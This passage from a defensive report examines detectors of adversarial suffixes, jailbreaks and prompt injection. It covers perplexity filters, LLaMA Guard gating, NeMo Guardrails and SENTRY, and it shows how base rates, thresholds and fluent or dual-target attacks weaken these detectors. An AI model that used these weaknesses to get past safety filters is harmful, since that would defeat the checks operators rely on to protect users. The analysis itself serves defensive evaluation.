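Here an alarm multiplies the odds that a text was optimized by 8, from 1:999 to about 1:125. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, there could be only 80 false alarms to match the 80 true ones, which requires a false positive rate of 80/99,900, or about 0.08%.

This table gives the share of alarms that are true when recall is 80%:

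| False positive rate | 1 in 10,000 optimized | 1 in 1,000 optimized | 4.2% optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 44% | 97% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually reduces recall as well.

Detectors of planted instructions, known as prompt injection, have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that the precision of one trained detector would fall from 0.893 to 0.070 if attacks went from one text in ten to one in 1,000. An alarm from that detector multiplies the odds of an attack by about 75. An alarm from CPD Online, the running sum of entropy from the previous section, multiplies them by less than 4, based on the recall and false positive rate implied by its best-F1 setting on LLaMA-2-7B.

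Choosing a threshold by its F1 score can make matters worse. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran a smaller test with benign prompts sampled to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. The threshold that gave windowed perplexity its best F1 flagged nearly every attack, but also 99% of the benign prompts. On a balanced test set like this one, a weak detector may have no threshold with a better F1 than flagging everything.

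*PromptShield* (2025) argues that a low false positive rate should be the priority because attacks are rare. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) accordingly reports recall at a false positive rate of 1% for detectors that screen the outputs of an AI agent's tools. Even 1% may be too high for this use. If an agent reads 30 harmless tool outputs per task, and false alarms are independent, 26% of its tasks will have at least one false alarm.

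Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.08%, a tester would need about 3,700 representative benign texts with no false alarms. That is more than three times as many as the matched-perplexity benchmark has for each model.

### What the operator does with an alarm

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the operator does next, and blocking the message does the most. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false positives interrupt legitimate work, reduce trust in the safeguard and add operating costs. If the odds that a flagged message was optimized are 1 to 125, blocking is worthwhile only if letting an optimized message through does more than 125 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. The refusals would also fall mostly on people who write in languages or about subjects that the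 scoring model predicts badly.

Sending the message to a check that uses more computation does much less harm when the alarm is false, because it only adds some computation and a short delay. Suppose this check catches 90% of the optimized messages it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 80 true and 9,990 false alarms, about 72 and 100 would remain, so 42% of the final alarms would be true. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both react to strange-looking text, they will flag many of the same hashes and misspelt messages.

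If a detector locates the suspicious passage, the operator can also delete that passage and answer the rest. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) built a filter of this kind in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*. One model splits the prompt into segments, and a small classifier trained on known suffixes labels each segment. The classifier doesn't compute surprisal, but the steps after it flags a passage would be much the same for a surprisal detector.

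The filter completely removed 76.4% of suffixes and left 2.9% of prompts empty. When the attacker could try 20 suffixes per request and needed only one to succeed, the filter cut the success rate from 81.1% to 1.8% on Llama 2 and from 92.1% to 16.9% on GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter left two innocuous words of a suffix in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 still answered the harmful request. Accuracy on ordinary language tasks mostly changed little, although it fell by 5.1% on one task.

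Deleting a passage without telling the user can do more damage than a refusal. Someone who pastes an error log and asks what went wrong could get a confident answer based on the question alone if the log is deleted. Khachaturov and Mullins's filter can instead raise a warning, which lets the operator record the message or send it to a stronger check. Marking the passage would also help a human reviewer, who could often see at once that it was a password, a table or a quotation in another language.

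Operators can also search their logs for repeated alarms, which may be more informative than single ones. If a detector flags each harmless message with a 10% chance, independently of the others, an ordinary account has about seven chances in a million of getting ten or more alarms in 20 messages. An account that sent 20 optimized messages would almost certainly get at least ten. If one account in 1,000 did this, about 99% of the accounts with ten or more alarms would be sending optimized text.

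However, one person's messages tend to resemble each other, so the false alarms would not be independent. Suppose that 1% of harmless accounts belong to people whose messages the detector flags half the time, perhaps because they write in a language the model handles poorly. About 59% of these accounts would reach the limit of ten alarms, and then only about 15% of all accounts that reached it would be sending optimized text. Comparing each account with its own history would help with consistent writing habits, but a new account has no history to compare.

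Logs may contain evidence of search that doesn't depend on surprisal. A search run against the service sends many variants of one request, more than a thousand even for the readable attacks on Gemini. An operator could look for these near-duplicates, however fluent they are. This wouldn't catch a text that someone had optimized elsewhere and sent once.

### Deciding when to call LLaMA Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested whether they could save computation by using CPD Online to select which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. CPD Online scored every prompt, and the system sent only those above a threshold to LLaMA Guard and treated the rest as benign.

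The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were requests with adversarial suffixes. The benign prompts again had about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. The table compares CPD Online with the best window for windowed perplexity and with overall perplexity:

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | |
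| After CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| After windowed perplexity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| After overall perplexity | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | |
| After CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| After windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| After overall perplexity | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.2% |

The savings depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reported the threshold that saved the most calls among those whose F1 rounded to the best value. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, the savings were 22.3% and 16.7%. The comparison also puts perplexity at a disadvantage, since a perplexity filter can hardly skip benign prompts that are more surprising than the attacks.

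With the first version of LLaMA Guard, skipping 7,301 calls saved about 67 of the 159 minutes of processing. The system also missed roughly 20 more attacks and raised roughly 45 fewer false alarms. These changes raised F1 slightly, but an operator who worries mainly about missed attacks might not consider them an improvement.

CPD Online sent more than half of the benign prompts to LLaMA Guard. That false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but as a first filter it still avoided two in five LLaMA Guard calls. A weak signal is most useful for deciding which prompts to check, because the operator would otherwise have checked them all.

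Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the 4.2% to approximate the share of toxic and unsafe inputs in real logs, which they put at 3% to 10%. The share of optimized inputs is probably much lower. At a lower share, the savings would barely change, since they come almost entirely from benign prompts, but precision would fall sharply. If one prompt in 1,000 carried a suffix and the error rates stayed the same, about 9% of the combined system's alarms would be true, compared with 7% for LLaMA Guard 1 alone.

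A more serious gap is that the stream includes no harmful requests without suffixes, although these probably make up most of the unsafe inputs in real logs. LLaMA Guard is meant to catch such requests, but a suffix detector has no suffix to detect in them. The measured loss of recall therefore doesn't count the ones that CPD Online would skip. If the stream had contained 600 of them, and CPD Online had skipped them as often as it skipped benign prompts, about 260 would have reached the model unchecked.

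In this experiment, the system flags a prompt only if both CPD Online and LLaMA Guard flag it. The combination therefore can't extend coverage to attacks that target both the main model and LLaMA Guard, although the paper's conclusion says it does. Running LLaMA Guard on every prompt and using CPD Online to trigger an additional check would avoid this problem, but it would add computation instead of saving it.

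### Who can compute the signal

A company that runs its own model can get the token probabilities needed to calculate surprisal and entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat the extra computation as negligible because the model processes the prompt anyway. They may slightly underestimate it, since software that only generates the next token can skip calculating probabilities for earlier positions.

Outside researchers and businesses that rent access to a model often can't get these numbers. Khachaturov and Mullins could test GPT-4.1-mini only on tasks that required written answers, because OpenAI's chat interface limited access to token probabilities. Some services return probabilities for the tokens the model generates, which help in judging the answer but don't provide a surprisal profile of the prompt.

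Scoring the prompt with a separate model, as Alon and Kamfonas did, avoids this problem and keeps the threshold valid when the main model changes. The deployed model usually handles more languages and more code than a small scorer, and it has the system prompt and earlier conversation as context, which makes ordinary messages less surprising. But each new version needs new thresholds, and companies now replace their models often.

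Running a separate model also adds delay. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives timings for perplexity checks that use a larger version of GPT-2. Over ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the recommended kind of set-up took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

### Perplexity checks in practice

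Perplexity filters have appeared in both official guidance and commercial software. The Australian government's cybersecurity guidance, the Information Security Manual, added control ISM-1924 in June 2024. According to the manual's chapter *Guidelines for software development* (2025), developers were to evaluate "the sentence perplexity of user prompts" to detect adversarial suffixes. The control applied to systems at every classification level.

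In September 2025 the control stopped naming perplexity or any other method, and it still named none in September 2026. Developers must still evaluate prompts for adversarial inputs or suffixes. The official summary, *Information security manual September 2025 changes* (2025), mentions a wider range of AI applications and a new reference to unintended behaviour, but not the removal of perplexity, so the change is weak evidence that officials had lost confidence in the method. They may have wanted a control that didn't prescribe a technique.

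NeMo Guardrails, which lets developers add checks to applications built on language models, still offers two perplexity checks, which developers have to switch on. One flags any text longer than 20 words if the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65. According to NVIDIA, this check catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

At that false positive rate, about 71% of alarms would be true even if only one message in 1,000 were a GCG prompt. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the check was bound to catch 49 of them. The result doesn't show how well it would detect new GCG prompts, let alone fluent attacks.

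The other check divides a text's length by its perplexity and flags scores above 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, the opposite of what a gibberish filter flags. A text of length 2,000 scores 100 if its perplexity is 20 and only 1 if its perplexity is 2,000. This makes sense for human-written jailbreaks, which are often long and fluent, but many harmless prompts are too. The check catches 31.19% of jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data with a false positive rate of 7.44%, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a prompt is a jailbreak by only about 4. NVIDIA found that many of the false alarms resembled system prompts.

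NVIDIA intends both checks only for English and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and code. When the toolkit can't reach the detector, it lets requests through and logs the failure but returns no error, so an operator who doesn't monitor the detector could mistake an outage for a period without attacks.

### Uncertainty in the answer

A detector can also measure the model's uncertainty about its answer instead of the surprisal of the prompt. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) proposed SENTRY, which measures this uncertainty after the model has generated ten tokens. They expected a model to be confident when it answers a harmless question or refuses a harmful one, but less confident when a jailbreak pushes it into an answer that its safety training discourages.

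SENTRY first searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal, and treats a refusal as a failed attack. For other answers it computes

score = Σ wᵢ · (−ln p(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the ith generated token and p(xᵢ) is its probability given everything before it. The weight wᵢ reflects how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token, and the weights add up to 1. Although its makers call the score entropy, it is a weighted average of surprisal.

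On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, typical scores were 0.44 for jailbreaks, 0.15 for harmless prompts and 0.12 for plain harmful requests. SENTRY caught all the successful jailbreaks there, with a precision of 0.72. On Vicuna, which had weaker safety training, jailbreaks scored no higher than harmless prompts and recall was 0.33.

The set-up makes these results hard to generalize. Most models faced 50 jailbreaks that wrapped different requests in the same template, so the test covers little more than one attack. Rubenbauer and colleagues also used the search for refusal phrases to decide which attacks had succeeded. They set the threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless scores, which flags a quarter of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a successful jailbreak, only 0.4% of alarms would be true, even if the detector caught every one.

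SENTRY could in principle catch a fluent jailbreak that no surprisal detector would flag, because it doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded. For the same reason, its alarms are weak evidence of whether anyone optimized the prompt. It also works only after the model has started to answer.

### Optimization, harm and intent

Whether a text was optimized doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A prompt optimized to retrieve facts is harmless, and a plainly worded request for help with a crime is harmful even if nobody optimized it.

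In the earlier example, an alarm may be only weak evidence of harm. Suppose that all 100 optimized messages are harmful, as are 3% of the other 99,900. The 3% figure is the low end of the range that Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite. If the detector flags ordinary harmful messages as often as harmless ones, its 10,070 alarms include 80 harmful optimized messages and about 300 harmful ordinary ones. About 3.8% of flagged messages are then harmful, compared with about 3.1% of all messages.

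At a false positive rate of 0.08%, about half of the flagged messages would be optimized. If everyone who sends optimized text means harm, just over half of the flagged messages would be harmful. If half of the optimized text came from software that tunes prompts for accuracy, the harmful share would fall to about 27%.

Even a correct alarm on a harmful text doesn't show what the sender intended. A security researcher may be testing a defence, or a student may have pasted in a strange string to ask what it is. In an indirect attack, the account that triggers the alarm usually belongs to the victim, who may only have asked for a summary of an email that someone else wrote. An operator who suspended accounts because of these alarms would punish such victims.
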